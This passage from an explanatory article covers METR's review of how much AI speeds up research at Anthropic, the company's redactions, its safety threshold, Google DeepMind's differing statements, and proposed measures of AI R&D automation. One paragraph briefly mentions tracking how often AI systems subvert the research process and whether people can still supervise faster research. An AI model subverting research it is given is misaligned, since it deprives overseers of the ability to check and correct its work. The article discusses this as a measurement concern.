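The last case is very hard to believe, since not even Anthropic's staff report anything close to 300. But the evidence doesn't show which of the other two is right. One has no limit on the speed-up and the other caps it at 5.7, so Anthropic could be accelerating now and still be close to a cap. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute grew faster too, the last case becomes more plausible, because labour would have had to contribute less.

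### What Anthropic kept secret

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it didn't want to help other AI developers go faster. METR could say what kinds of evidence were missing, including important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need this evidence to check METR's claims about bottlenecks and AI's share.

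Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up research, but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

METR also disclosed some limits on its independence. Anthropic didn't pay for the work but gave METR free use of its AI. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. Partway through the work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety research.

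METR used the same access to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

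The distinction mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at 2. Cotra describes the July version as saying that Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Estimates vary from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, so they are too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its amended securities filing in November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed.

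### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organizational investment.

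But a month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements can both be true. Ideas get harder to find, so Google DeepMind needed more research effort just to keep its index rising at the same rate, and AI might have supplied much of that extra effort. A steady trend doesn't show how the company would have done without its newer AIs, and the progress multiplier depends on that comparison. METR's estimate for Anthropic has the same problem because it compares the company with its own past.

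Kavukcuoglu may also have been talking about newer models than the October report covered, or about how often the company releases models. The 88% doesn't help much either way, because a researcher has contributed to a change whether they spent a minute steering an AI through a day's work or rewrote half of it.

The difference between the companies may also be real. Anthropic could have stronger AI for research, or use it better, and its slow start could exaggerate its acceleration. A trend for the whole industry can hide such differences. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found an example in the industry's revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of that acceleration occurred because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year, became a larger part of the total.

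### Better measures

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. They argue that no single measure is reliable but that several together can make up for one another's weaknesses. Many of the measures correspond to quantities that forecasters currently have to guess for their models.

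| Proposed measure | What it would help to estimate |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | How quickly AI takes over tasks as effective compute grows (v in Kwa's model) |
| Randomized comparisons of people and AI | Labour uplift on particular tasks |
| Staff surveys | How fast labour uplift is growing |
| How researchers spend their time | The share of work left to people, and how well coding substitutes for other work |
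| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | When AI's research taste becomes good enough to replace people's |
| Number of researchers | Growth in human labour |
| How a company divides its compute | Experiment compute, and the chips that AI workers use |
| Capital's share of research spending | The weight of compute (a) and, over time, ρ |

Records of how researchers spend their time would be especially useful. In Kwa's calculation, researchers spend 17% of their time on coding if the elasticity is 0.5 and 83% if it is 2, so even rough records could distinguish between these cases. Chan and colleagues think a company would need somewhat more effort to collect these records than to count staff or divide up its compute.

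Data on capital's share of spending is easier to collect but harder to interpret. If labour can't easily replace experiments, compute's share should rise as AI makes labour abundant. But AI workers also run on chips, so capital's share would rise at a company that replaced staff with AI even if experiments had become no more important. The company would have to count the chips used for AI workers separately from those used for experiments.

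None of these measures alone would show how quickly ideas get harder to find (β). Researchers would need several years of data on algorithmic progress, labour and experiment compute to estimate that, but Anthropic redacted its estimates of algorithmic progress.

Some of the other measures, such as how often AI systems subvert the research process and how well people catch AI's mistakes, wouldn't help to predict dates. Chan and colleagues propose them because faster research could leave people less able to supervise it. They also want companies to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research, since safety is harder to measure and so may be harder to automate.

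To deal with commercial secrecy, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only totals for the whole industry. They consider capital's share of spending and how companies divide their compute good candidates for such reporting. Outside researchers could meanwhile estimate staff numbers and compute use from public sources, as Epoch AI already does for compute.
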